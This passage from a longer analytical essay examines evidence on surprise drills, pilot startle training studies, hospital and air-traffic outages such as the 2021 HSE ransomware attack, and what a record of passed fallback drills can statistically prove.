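The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect. If the success rate fell from 80% to 30%, as it did for the pilots, about 15 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect it. A fall from 80% to 60% would need about 80 teams in each group, or more than 300 in all. A single hospital could hardly provide that many, so either several hospitals would have to run the same experiment, or the experiment would have to measure the time to the first correct dose, which usually needs fewer teams.

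If group A did about as well as group D, announced drills would be a fair test of how these teams start working on paper. A large gap between A and B would strengthen the case for drills without notice. A large gap between B and C would favour announced sessions with hidden content, because knowing what will fail would matter more than knowing the date. If the biggest gap were between C and D, the main problem would be that staff had forgotten the procedure, and the hospital would gain more from practising it more often than from keeping drill dates secret.

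## Whether practising unpredictable failures prepares people for real ones

An organiser can announce a drill without revealing what will go wrong in it. An airline pilot, for example, knows weeks ahead when she is due in the simulator, but her instructor doesn't have to tell her that an engine will lose power gradually instead of stopping outright. Supporters say this compromise keeps the practical advantages of an announced drill while still making participants work out what is wrong.

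The case for practising unpredictable failures depends on transfer, which means applying what people practised to situations they did not practise. Nobody can rehearse every failure, so a session that prepares pilots only for the failures in it has limited value, however surprising those failures were.

### Why hidden content might teach more

An instructor can make practice less predictable by withholding information about what will fail. She can also vary the details from run to run, such as which engine fails, the speed and the wind. Or she can mix types of failure, so that the remedy for one may be wrong for the next.

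Each change is supposed to teach something that plain repetition leaves out. Without a briefing, trainees have to search the instruments, form a guess and test it, as they would in a real failure. When the details vary, trainees can learn which features of the problem matter, because those stay the same. Mixing different failures makes them choose a remedy as well as apply it. Maths teachers call this mixed review. A pupil who solves twenty problems in a row with Pythagoras's theorem gets good at using it, but never has to decide whether it applies.

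According to the theory, trainees who repeatedly find the right frame unaided learn more about how the system behaves, and can use that knowledge in failures they have never seen. The theory also predicts that people will look worse during the more effective kind of practice, which is awkward for anyone who organises drills.

### Surprise in the aviation rules

Aviation regulators moved in this direction before there was much evidence for it. In 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Advanced Qualification Program, which lets an airline replace the standard training requirements with its own FAA-approved programme. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual on evidence-based training in 2013. Under this approach, airlines use data on what goes wrong in flight to choose exercises, and they assess general abilities such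 as solving problems and keeping track of the situation.

In 2015, the FAA issued guidance on upsets, in which an aircraft goes well outside its normal attitude or speed, and its European counterpart, EASA, proposed rules on them. Both documents dealt with startle and surprise. In 2017, Landman and colleagues wrote that the new rules recommended that airlines include startle and surprise in upset training.

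European rules now go further. Masson (2026), in *Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect*, an article on EASA's community website, writes that airlines must address startle and surprise in three kinds of training: teamwork, upsets and evidence-based training. But airlines can do this in a classroom, and the requirement would give pilots practice in diagnosis only if it also made airlines hide what will fail in the simulator.

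*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report that the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the airline KLM wrote for the European regulator, EASA, includes airlines' replies to a March 2016 questionnaire. Of Air France, Lufthansa, British Airways and Air New Zealand, two did not specifically cover startle and surprise in the simulator. The other two did so mainly in upset training, focusing on particular events such as a stall. All four were developing new programmes, so their training has probably changed since.

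The airlines also said that pilots tend to find out which events a new training cycle contains soon after it starts. Rules cannot easily prevent this. Some airlines let the instructor choose the events, but only from a limited set, because suitable scenarios are hard to develop in large numbers. A session with hidden content can therefore become predictable within weeks, as the first participants tell their colleagues what it contains.

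The report recommended that airlines stop publishing full lesson plans and present the same failure in different forms. For example, crews might sometimes face a slow leak instead of an explosive loss of cabin pressure.

### Two ways of practising the same failures

The Dutch team behind the stall experiment tested the theory directly in a study reported in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised in a simulator at Delft University of Technology that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. The researchers divided the pilots into two groups of ten at random, except for three whom they moved to balance the groups' experience.

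Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about 30 minutes of flying. An engine failed during six take-offs and four low passes over a runway, and the rudder failed during another four low passes. Most of these runs illustrated one principle. When one engine pushes harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side. The controls can correct this only while air flows over them fast enough. Below about 80 knots in this aircraft, they can't counteract a single engine at high power. Adding power then strengthens the turn and roll, and reducing power on the good engine helps.

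One group of pilots practised with predictable failures. The researchers told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond. For the take-offs, they also told them when the engine would fail and whether to abort. The pilots flew all the take-offs first, then all the rudder failures, then the remaining engine failures, with little or no change between repetitions.

The other group flew its runs in pairs. Before the first run of each pair, the pilots knew only that something would fail. The researchers then explained the failure and how to respond, and the pilots flew a second run with different details. The timing, side, wind and visibility varied, and the types of failure alternated.

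As the theory predicts, practice went less smoothly for the unpredictable group. These pilots took longer to name the rudder failures throughout, and the engine failures in the first pair of low passes. Both groups rated the session as highly enjoyable. An organiser who judged the two programmes by performance during practice would have picked the predictable one.

In the main test, pilots took off in a crosswind from a shorter runway at another airport. The right engine slowly lost more than half its power. The left engine faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately but never together, and had never had to work out how to land with uneven thrust.

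| In the main surprise test | After unpredictable practice | After predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed reached 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight in which pilots set the engines differently to help control the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
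| How easy the failures were to understand, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| How surprising they were, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Differences in throttle use may explain why the landings differed. Pilots in the unpredictable group mostly came in with little power, which kept the aircraft controllable. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to losing control of the roll by adding power when the aircraft could least tolerate it.

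Eleven of the 20 pilots landed on the runway. If the type of practice made no difference, any 11 of the 20 were equally likely to be the successful ones, and there are 167,960 ways to pick 11 pilots out of 20. In 450 of these, nine come from the first group and two from the second. In another 10, all ten of the first group succeed and one of the second. Equally lopsided splits in the other direction add 460 more, for a total of 920, so chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 0.5% of the time.

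Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 0.55% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test (two-sided p ≈ 0.0055). The researchers used a chi-square test, which gave p = 0.002, but this approximation is less accurate with so few people.

Unpredictable practice almost certainly helped in this test, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates is roughly 27 to 87 percentage points.

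### What the Delft experiment leaves open

The researchers gave one group less information, more varied details and a mixed order of failures all at once, so the experiment cannot show which change made the difference. This matters to planners, who can reorder the exercises in a session without extra work but need time to invent new ones.

The study also had no group without practice, so it only compares two kinds of half-hour practice. Two out of ten is a poor score, but predictable practice may still have been better than none, and the design cannot rule out that it left pilots worse prepared by getting them used to one pattern.

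Three pilots in the unpredictable group briefly lost control of the roll during practice, and they may have learned more from the fright than from the rest of the session. The difference in landings remained statistically significant with these three excluded. Making mistakes in practice may still be part of how the method works.

The experiment supports hiding what a drill will contain, but it provides little evidence about hiding when the drill will happen. Every pilot had agreed to come, and the unpredictable group knew that each practice run would contain a failure. The researchers also explained each failure after the first attempt, so a surprise drill that ends without an explanation omits the teaching these pilots received.

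The experiment's biggest limitation is that the researchers tested the pilots soon after the practice. An airline pilot may meet an engine failure two years after last practising one, and a nurse may meet a computer outage after even longer. The experiment did not examine whether the advantage of mixed and varied practice lasts or vanishes within weeks. The practice was also short, and the researchers did not train the pilots until they were proficient.

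The school lockdown studies could not settle whether people should master a fixed script before practising variations. The Delft experiment bears on this question. Its pilots began varied practice after only two ordinary circuits in an unfamiliar aircraft and one announced exercise in landing without the rudder, and they did better than the group that repeated fixed exercises. But they averaged more than 9,000 flying hours and had all learned about engine failures long before. People who had never seen a procedure might need to learn its steps first, as the kindergartners did.

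### A failure outside the practised principle

Between the practice and the main test, the researchers gave both groups a different surprise. From takeoff, the displayed speed fell one knot further below the true speed every second. Pilots could detect the fault by comparing the display with the aircraft's pitch, climb and response to the controls. The practice had not covered false instruments.

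The groups did not clearly differ on this test. Pilots who had practised unpredictably took an average of 118 seconds to name the problem, compared with 136 for the others. Ratings of surprise, startle and understanding were also similar. This suggests that unpredictable practice taught pilots about uneven thrust and low speed without making them generally better at handling surprises. The researchers had included the test partly to check whether one group was simply better at coping with the unexpected, and they found no sign of that.

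However, this test was weak. With nine usable times in each group, the data were consistent with the unpredictable group being anywhere from about 15 seconds slower to about 50 seconds faster. The test could easily have missed a modest general benefit.

The two tests also measured success differently. The clearest result in the main test was whether the pilot landed on the runway, while the other test mostly measured how long the pilot took to name the fault. In the main test, too, the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to name the fault. Unpredictable practice may therefore have improved what pilots did about a failure more than how fast they identified it. A theory about diagnosis would not quite predict this, although the pilots who had unpredictable practice did find the failures easier to understand. The contrast between the two tests rests largely on the pilots'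 ratings.

The practical lesson for planning fallback drills is to choose failures that share a principle. A hospital ward could practise the loss of its electronic record, a record that shows yesterday's doses without any alert, and a printed patient list that is missing two patients. In each case, staff have to decide which source of information to trust and how to check it. The Delft evidence suggests such practice might help with a new kind of record failure. There is no reason to think it would help much with a power cut or a staff shortage, which call for different knowledge.

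### Teaching people to cope with surprise itself

If practice carries over mainly to related failures, another approach is to train people to manage the reaction that all surprises have in common. Several groups have given pilots a short routine for use after any shock. KLM's version is called "unload, roll, power", after a drill its pilots already knew for recovering an aircraft. The pilot leans back, breathes deeply, relaxes and checks on the other pilot. Each then says what they see, hear, feel and smell before they think ahead and decide.

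In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) tested a similar routine with 24 Dutch airline pilots. Twelve learned four steps with the initials COOL: calm down, observe the basic readings and say them aloud, outline the problem, and lead by forming a plan and carrying it out. The other twelve learned about startle and surprise and flew the same practice scenarios without the routine. Immediately afterwards, each pilot flew alone through four failures, such as cargo that broke loose on take-off and slid towards the tail.

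| Share of scoring criteria met, on average | Taught the routine | Not taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that made the rest of the flight safer | 60% | 34% |
| Diagnosis of the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |

The trained pilots made better decisions (p = 0.005). For example, they were more likely to climb higher before landing to give themselves more room. But they handled the first moments worse (p = 0.023), were no better at diagnosis and did not report less anxiety. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved, so the better decisions did not depend on finding the cause.

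The most worrying result is that the training worsened pilots' initial response. The researchers had told the pilots that flying the aircraft always came before the routine, but when the cargo moved, five of the eight trained pilots who lost control of the nose and whose recordings survived began reading out instruments before they had recovered. One took a deep breath and started the routine while the aircraft was stalling.

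The researchers suggested that pilots may have been too keen to try out what they had just learned, and that starting the routine with a step called "fly" might help. Such keenness is plausible because the test came right after the lesson, but that timing could also have made the routine's benefits larger than usual.

van Middelaar (2018), in *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a Delft thesis, also reported on a four-step routine. Trained pilots did no better than the others when something first went wrong, but significantly better when a second upset followed. She is a co-author of the 2020 paper, and the two probably describe the same experiment with different scoring, so they should not count as two confirmations. Both accounts agree that the benefit comes later in an emergency. The thesis found no gain in the first response and the paper found a loss.

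Other results look more favourable at first. In *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017), a Flight Safety Foundation article, the airline captain and researcher Mike Gillen describes a study of 40 two-pilot crews. Some crews had a briefing and one hour in the simulator to learn a set of calls: pitch to the horizon, power to 80 percent, level the wings, then analyse the problem. Half of the 40 crews faced iced-up speed sensors at high altitude, much like the crew of flight 447, and the other half had a landing gear warning on approach while their fuel ran down.

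Evaluators scored the crews from 1 to 5, where 3 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence. At high altitude, the 11 trained crews averaged 3.72 and the 9 untrained crews 2.67. At low altitude, ten trained crews averaged 3.70 and ten untrained crews 2.60. These gaps are about one and a half times the typical spread between crews, which is a very large effect for an hour of practice.

The untrained crews got no extra time in the simulator, so the article gives no way to separate the effect of the calls from that of an extra hour's flying. It does not report whether crews were randomly assigned or whether the evaluators knew which crews had been trained. All 40 crews eventually recovered, so the training improved only how well they handled the event. Gillen's routine may have an advantage over COOL's breathing and observing because its first three steps stabilise the aircraft. This might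 explain why it helped where COOL hindered, but no study compared the two.

The EASA-funded KLM experiment had no untrained comparison group. It involved 44 pilots, although its summary gives the number as 40. They had a 90-minute classroom lesson and about an hour of coaching in the simulator. Instructors scored 19 of the pilots before and after the full course. The number who collected information systematically rose from 8 to 16, the only change reported as statistically significant. The number who kept calm and avoided sudden actions fell from 17 to 15.

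The pilots faced different failures before and after the course, and by the end the instructors knew that every pilot had taken it. Part of the score also came close to measuring obedience, since pilots whom an instructor has just told to call out observations will probably call out more of them. Landman and colleagues made a similar criticism, that the pilots' task was to carry out the routine properly, not to make the best decisions. Even as a measure of obedience, the results were mixed. About 70% of pilots used the breathing technique after the classroom lesson, but only 50% used it at the end of the simulator session the same day.

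### Whether pilots use the routine when it counts

After the KLM course, pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10, and 39 of the 44 said that they would or probably would use the technique. About two months later, 18 of them answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine had experienced a startling or surprising event since the course, and one had used the technique to control his or her emotions. The other eight could not say why they hadn't. Seven respondents had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

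Nine people are too few for a reliable rate, and pilots who did not reply may have behaved differently. But enthusiasm on the day was a poor predictor of later behaviour. These are the only data from any of these experiments on what pilots did after going back to work.

Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 airline pilots who could use a similar routine, the "Reset Method", on ordinary flights. The pilots felt better prepared and less stressed with it. Some found it hard to fit into urgent situations such as an upset or an emergency landing, and one reason they gave for skipping it was the urge to act quickly.

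The survey calls this the "startle paradox", meaning that the method is hardest to use when it would help most. The answers are self-reports, so they show what pilots think of the method, not whether they fly better with it. A pilot who used the method and recovered from a fault may credit it even if they would have recovered without it.

The trial and survey results are fairly consistent. A routine for coping with surprise seems useful once the aircraft is under control and there is time to think, but it does not reliably help in the first seconds and may interfere. Nurses who lose their electronic record are under less time pressure, so pausing to breathe and take stock would do them much less harm than it did the pilots in the cargo scenario. The routine might therefore suit nurses better than pilots, but the trials did not include any nurses.

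### Whether scenarios can "inoculate" people

The strongest official-sounding objection to relying on scenarios is in the EASA article. Masson lists among the research findings that traditional scenario training alone cannot "inoculate" pilots against surprise, because unexpected events are unpredictable. A reader could take this to mean that someone tested scenario training and found that it failed.

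The original passage in EASA's report argues more narrowly that if nearly anything can surprise a pilot, limiting surprise training to particular events will not protect pilots against new surprises. It draws on a study by Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch (2005) of 638 reports of surprising events in flight, where the surprises came from the aircraft's position, air traffic control, other crew members, automation, weather and much else. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not express EASA's own view.

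This inference from a list of causes shows that no set of scenarios can contain every surprise. The argument also depends on the claim that practising some surprises does not help with others, which the list does not show. Practice can carry over to new cases, as when children learn to add without practising every possible sum.

In the Delft experiment, varied scenarios prepared pilots for a combination of failures they had never met, but had no clear effect on how they handled an unrelated fault. So scenario training carries over to related problems, at least for a few minutes after the lesson, and the claim that it cannot inoculate holds for unrelated ones. The word "traditional" in Masson's version also matters, because the predictable group had something close to traditional training and only two of its ten pilots landed on the runway.

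The same report recommends more varied simulator exercises, so it evidently does not dismiss scenarios as useless. The coping routine it offers as an alternative also relied on scenarios for its practical lessons. And if the routine generally protected people against surprise, more than one of the nine pilots who met a surprise would probably have used it.

Masson also writes that surprise made the outcome worse in over 70% of the accidents reviewed. The table in the EASA report gives 72.4% for accidents, but 70.5% for flights that continued normally. Surprise often makes a situation harder, but these similar figures don't support the idea that this alone separates accidents from ordinary flights.

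### The missing trial

The CAA's *Pilot training review* (2017), a literature review commissioned by the British aviation regulator, named the evaluation of training courses as one of the main gaps in knowledge. It found many studies that described a weakness in pilots and recommended training for it, but few that described the training. The experiments above have partly filled this gap, but none combined random assignment with a surprise test months after training.

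Random assignment, with equal simulator time for everyone, would show whether the content of the training matters or only the extra hour in the simulator. A delay before the test would show whether the benefit lasts until a real failure is likely to happen. A test without notice would show whether people use what they learned when they aren't expecting a failure.

An airline could run such a trial during a normal training cycle. It would randomly assign crews to the usual scripted exercises, to the same exercises made unpredictable and varied, or to scripted exercises plus a coping routine. All three groups would train for the same number of hours. Half of the crews in each group would take the test within a week and the other half after six months. Comparing the halves would show how quickly the effects of each kind of training fade.

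Every crew would face one failure related to the practice and one unrelated to it, with the same measure of success for both. The measure could be whether the crew landed safely within set limits, or how long it took to regain a safe speed and attitude. Using the same measure would avoid the problem with the Delft tests, in which the related and unrelated failures had different main measures. Evaluators would score the flight data without knowing how a crew had trained.

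In Delft, success rose from 20% to 90%. If half of that advantage remained after the delay, giving rates of 20% and 55%, about 30 crews per group would usually be enough to detect it, or about 180 crews for three kinds of training and two test dates. If only a 15-point advantage remained, the trial would need more than 100 crews per group, and several airlines would have to take part.

Testing the training would cost little compared with giving it to everyone without knowing whether it works. The EASA report estimated that an airline with 3,000 pilots would spend about €7.4 million to develop a course in coping with startle and surprise and teach it to all of them once. An airline can't teach so many people at the same time, so if it drew lots for the order in which crews took the course, those still waiting would form a fair comparison group at little extra expense.

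The test without notice is the hard part, because crews expect trouble in a simulator, and the airlines told EASA that this removes most of the surprise. An airline could borrow the hospital experiment's solution by getting general consent at the start of the year and running the test during a session on another subject, such as a new fuel-saving approach. The first few crews would tell others about the test, so the airline would have to vary the failures and use each version equally often in every group.

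Hospitals could make the last step more realistic than airlines can. An airline cannot fail an engine with passengers on board to test the crew, but a hospital can tell a ward during an ordinary shift to treat its electronic record as lost, while the record keeps running in the background for safety. If the wards had been randomly assigned to scripted or varied practice months earlier, the time each took to give its first correct dose using paper records would show which kind of practice had the more lasting effect.

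## Whether confidence in manual fallback rests on tests

Hospitals have lost access to their electronic records for weeks at a time, usually because criminals encrypted the data and demanded a ransom. Many had said beforehand, in a policy or a statement, that staff could work without the records. Comparing those claims with what happened is a rougher test than a trial, because hospitals differ in many ways besides their preparation. But the outages were real and long, and the hospitals could not choose which shift would face them.

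### What staff know about working without the record

In *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform*, a survey of about 460 staff in a Kenyan hospital system, 95.9% agreed they had received adequate training on the electronic record. Only 27.2% felt there were procedures for continuing to treat patients when it was down. The hospitals may have had such procedures, but staff who didn't know about them couldn't have followed them. Staff were also losing everyday practice with paper, as only 10.9% still wrote anything in paper records.

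Earlier outages can also leave staff with more confidence than they should have. *No paper, but the same routines*, an interview study of physicians at two Norwegian hospitals, found that every department had been through downtime and none of the physicians had seen it harm a patient. But most of these outages were planned, so departments could prepare, and the unplanned ones lasted up to about an hour, which a ward can get through by postponing whatever needs the computer.

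*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that prepared thoroughly for a scheduled shutdown. The hospital handed out user guides, trained doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and ran mock drills of writing and filling prescriptions. But staff were switching to an emergency prescription program on a known date, so the exercise was closer to learning new software than to working by hand. The hospital could learn little from it about how staff would handle a sudden loss of the system at night.

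### Ireland's health service in 2021

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers across Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), which switched off all its systems to contain the attack. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, and many went back to pen and paper. The HSE's board hired PwC to review its preparations, and the resulting report, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), is the most detailed public account of a health service losing nearly all its computers at once.

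The HSE adopted a business continuity policy in 2016, but nobody had documented who was responsible for it, and PwC found no evidence that anyone had audited whether services could continue. The HSE's crisis plans assumed that critical systems would stay available to responders. Its own risk register rated a cyberattack as "likely", which meant a 75% probability, but there was little sign that anyone had used the register to plan for one.

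The HSE had rehearsed for extreme weather and outbreaks of infectious disease, and some hospitals held exercises often, but PwC found no evidence that the national crisis team had ever rehearsed losing the HSE's own systems. Some clinicians had practised switching to paper, which PwC said helped. But hospitals had mostly designed these workarounds for losing one system for a limited time. A doctor can phone for a result if only the laboratory system fails, but on 14 May the networked phones had failed too.

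Staff first expected the outage to last days or weeks, but it lasted far longer. A month after the attack, the HSE had restored about half of its applications, and by 21 September it had restored 1,075 of 1,087. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, and PwC thought recovery would otherwise have taken considerably longer.

Several things broke that a drill could have exposed cheaply:

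- Some hospitals could not get at their continuity plans, because nobody had printed them.
- Some hospitals told patients to come in unless they heard otherwise, while others told them to stay at home unless called.
- Staff who had never worked on paper risked missing information because it was laid out differently.
- Hospitals tracked beds on whiteboards and stand-alone laptops and sent runners with laboratory samples. One surgeon asked where a patient was who had already had the operation.
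- Staff had used personal email, WhatsApp and paper without planning how to get the information back into the record, which left a long job of copying and correcting.

According to The Stack, a technology news site, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

PwC attributes the poor preparation to emergencies having become normal. Coping with Covid-19, a nurses' strike and severe storms had made the HSE confident that it could handle a crisis, so it saw less need to prepare for other kinds. Some of that experience did help, as the crisis team met at 08:30 on the first morning using a routine from the pandemic. But getting through a storm with its computers running teaches a hospital little about working without them.

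PwC looked at a sample of hospitals, relied on documents and interviews, and did not check everything it was told. It reported that disruption varied a lot between sites but did not compare sites that had drilled with sites that had not, so the review can't show how much harm drills would have prevented.

### Ascension in 2024

Ascension, an American Catholic health system with 140 hospitals, lost the use of its electronic records, some of its phones and its systems for ordering tests and drugs in a cyberattack on 8 May 2024. The next day it said that its care teams were "trained for these kinds of disruptions", according to WFDD, a public radio station. A nurse, Ruckle, told reporters that he "had no training" for the attack. Both statements could be true in a company of that size, and the word "trained" does not show how many staff had practised, for how long, or when.

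Length was again the weak point. One person interviewed in the same report said that most emergency plans he had seen were designed for one to three days. Ascension took 37 days to restore its records everywhere, which was longer than usual but not extraordinary. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on a different computer failure, puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days. A hospital could therefore pass an honest test of a three-day plan that covered only about an eighth of the average downtime.

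Two days into the outage, Michigan Public (2024) reported that staff at one Detroit hospital had received an email telling them to keep counting patients in Google Sheets and to "innovate with sustainable workarounds". The email suggests that the hospital had no tested method ready for a long outage. With pagers down at two Wichita hospitals, staff announced medical emergencies over the loudspeakers, according to Fortune (2024). More than two weeks into the outage, staff were still using makeshift methods to deliver laboratory results and scan readings, the New York Times reported in The Star's *Fallout from cyberattack at Ascension Hospitals persists, causing delays in patient care* (2024).

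More than a dozen doctors and nurses told KFF Health News and Michigan Public that the attack had compromised care, describing lost or delayed results and medication errors. An intensive care nurse in Wichita said she had nearly given a patient the wrong drug.

These press reports are weaker evidence than the Irish review. Reporters look for clinicians with something alarming to tell, hospitals make medication errors with computers too, and nobody has published error rates from before and during the outage. No official review comparable to PwC's appears to be public. The reports are good evidence of how long staff worked on paper and how they managed, but poor evidence of how many patients were harmed as a result.

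Other attacks have disabled hospital systems that a paper-charting drill leaves out. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of case studies and social media posts, lists failures of door locks, pagers, networked fridges for blood products and the pneumatic tubes that carry specimens. Some work has no paper version. In one attack described in *Are you ready for a cyberattack?*, a few radiotherapy patients waited two weeks to start treatment while staff rebuilt the software that plans the doses. A hospital needs to know beforehand which patients can wait.

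### Seven terminals for British air traffic

On 28 August 2023, the fallback used by Britain's air traffic controllers worked as designed, but more than 700,000 people still had their journeys disrupted. Controllers need flight plans, which give each aircraft's route. A computer system normally processes these plans for NATS (En Route), or NERL, the company that controls traffic over the UK. According to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris contained the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software chose the wrong one and concluded that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, about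 20 seconds after the plan had arrived.

NERL later wrote that entering flight data by hand allowed "safe service to continue". This was true, since nobody reported a safety incident caused by the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 the system handles in a typical busy hour. NERL cut the number of flights allowed in, at one point to 30 an hour. The review panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

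The main problem at the Swanwick control centre was probably a lack of capacity rather than a lack of practice. Its staff already entered data by hand in normal times to correct the few plans that the system rejected. The centre had seven terminals, so 60 plans an hour meant about one plan every seven minutes at each. At that rate, 800 plans an hour would need more than 90 terminals and the people to run them. A drill in which one operator entered one plan would have succeeded without revealing this shortage. The Prestwick centre had terminals too, but its staff had not learned to enter complete plans.

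NERL estimated that enough staff to cover 80% of the computer's work would cost £10.75 million a year, and argued that so much manual entry would also introduce more errors. The panel agreed that the extra staff were not justified. One failure cost about as much as employing them for seven to nine years, so on cost alone they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened more often than once in that period. An organisation can reasonably choose a small fallback, but it should state the size, because an airline told "we can enter plans by hand" may not realise that this means less than a tenth of normal traffic.

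Repairs also took longer than they might have. Because it was a public holiday, the engineer with detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home, and needed an hour and a half to reach the site after attempts to fix it remotely failed. Staff contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. An unannounced holiday test of the call-out procedure could have shown NERL how long its engineers would wait before phoning the manufacturer.

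### What the confidence surveys measure

In April 2026, trade publications reported that 94% of IT managers were confident that their recovery plans covered agentic AI (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), but only 32% tested the plans monthly. The figures come from Keepit's *New survey highlights gap between perceived AI readiness and tested disaster recovery*. Keepit sells cloud backup, so it benefits when companies worry about recovery. It ran the survey with the trade magazine CIO among companies with more than 1,000 employees, according to Keepit's *Agentic AI is moving fast. Is disaster recovery keeping up?* The survey had 301 respondents in six countries, according to CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026).

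The two figures differ less than they seem to, because the 68% who do not test monthly include any company that tests every quarter. Keepit itself chose monthly testing as the minimum. According to Campus Technology, about 90% had tested large-scale data recovery at least once.

The same article reports that 52% had doubts about whether their plans covered agentic AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% reported both confidence and doubts. Keepit also gives an average readiness rating of only 3.16 out of 5. Respondents probably found it easy to say they were confident.

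The survey can't show whether anyone's confidence was misplaced, because nobody checked the answers against an actual recovery. It also concerns restoring data and systems, so the 94% figure isn't evidence about manual fallback. A company could restore every file within an hour and still have no employee who can do the AI system's work in the meantime.

A second vendor's survey, by Quest Software, which sells identity security products, found that 24% of organisations tested disaster recovery every six months and another 24% never did, according to AAP, an Australian news agency. Like the first survey, it has a commercial interest behind it and covers only data recovery, but "never" is clearer evidence of too little testing than "less than monthly".

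Keepit's records of what customers did are more informative than the opinions. Campus Technology reports that the company found no extra restore activity after three widely reported events, including the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and Microsoft's outages of October 2025. Other people's outages apparently didn't prompt these customers to check their own backups.

### Real and fake fallback

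People who write about AI safety have begun to distinguish real fallback from fake fallback. Fallback is real if the organisation has defined what triggers it, staff know who may switch the automation off and have drilled the change to manual work, and managers have watched a team keep the service within its safety limits. Fake fallback exists in slides and risk registers, where people write that staff will "switch to manual" and nobody checks. One test is whether the organisation could run for 72 hours without its AI, under stress, this week.

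The distinction was made with AI in chemical plants and hospitals in mind, but it fits the older cases. Ireland's 2016 policy was mostly fake by this standard. NERL's manual entry was real and small, which the two labels do not capture well. Most fallbacks probably lie somewhere in between, so it is more useful to ask what kind of evidence supports the claim:

| Evidence for the fallback | What it can show | What it can still miss |
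|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Somebody has thought about the failure | Whether anyone can find the plan or follow it |
| Talk-through, in which people describe what they would do | Departments that each expect the other to act | How long the steps take and whether people can do them |
| Announced drill | Prepared people can carry out the steps | How an ordinary shift would cope |
| No-notice drill | The people on duty can start the fallback | Hidden technical links, because the real system is still running |
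| Live withdrawal | What else stops when the system does | Losses bigger or longer than the limits of the test |
| Survived outage | The whole fallback worked once, outside anyone's control | Whether it still works after staff and software have changed |

The order is only a rough guide. A Norwegian ward that got through a half-hour outage had weaker evidence than a ward that got through a whole night in a surprise drill. Evidence also gets weaker over time, since a hospital that worked on paper for a month five years ago may have replaced many of the nurses who did it.

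A useful claim would state what failed, how much of the normal workload people handled, for how long, which staff took part and when. A manager can check "Two ordinary night shifts gave every dose on time for 12 hours without the record last March", but not "Our teams are trained".

### What a run of passed drills can prove

Organisations that do hold drills often cite an unbroken run of passes. Suppose that a fallback has the same unknown chance of failing, p, every time it is needed, and that one drill doesn't affect the next. The chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable coincidence. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

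p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills passed, with no failure | Chance of failure that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures are upper bounds on the failure rate, not estimates of it. A perfect fallback would also pass five drills out of five, and a ward whose staff used paper for years has other reasons for confidence. But a hospital that drills once a year and has passed five times cannot claim, on that record alone, that its fallback would work more than 55% of the time. It would need 30 years of passes to lower the bound on failure to 10%.

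A hospital can gather evidence faster by drilling many wards. If it picks 30 wards at random and all pass, it can say with about 95% confidence that no more than about 10% of its wards would fail such a drill. This assumes that the wards are independent, and in a hospital-wide outage they are not. Each ward might pass its own drill by phoning the pharmacy, but in an outage all 30 would phone at once.

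A long drill record with some failures can be more informative than a short one with none. New York's mystery-patient programme had 21 failures in 95 drills, which puts its failure rate between about 15% and 31%. A hospital that has passed all five of its drills knows only that its failure rate is between 0 and 45%.

This arithmetic assumes that a drill resembles a real failure, but announced drills test people who have had time to prepare. A ward's paper fallback might work from nine to five on weekdays, when the experienced nurses and the pharmacist are there, and fail at all other times. Ten announced drills on weekday mornings would all succeed, and the formula would give an upper bound of 26% on the chance of failure. But weekday office hours make up only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the fallback would fail in 76% of outages that began at random times. Twenty more weekday morning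 drills would lower the bound to 10% without changing the real chance of failure.

The example is extreme, but real failures do happen at such times. The attackers in the Irish case struck at one in the morning, and the British system failed on a public holiday. The remedy is to choose each drill's time, shift and length at random from the conditions in which a failure could happen, and to keep the choices secret.

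Even a good sample provides little evidence about rare conditions. NERL's system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before the combination that stopped it came up. By the same formula, that record could not rule out a failure rate of one in five million plans, which at 800 plans an hour would average one failure about every 260 days.

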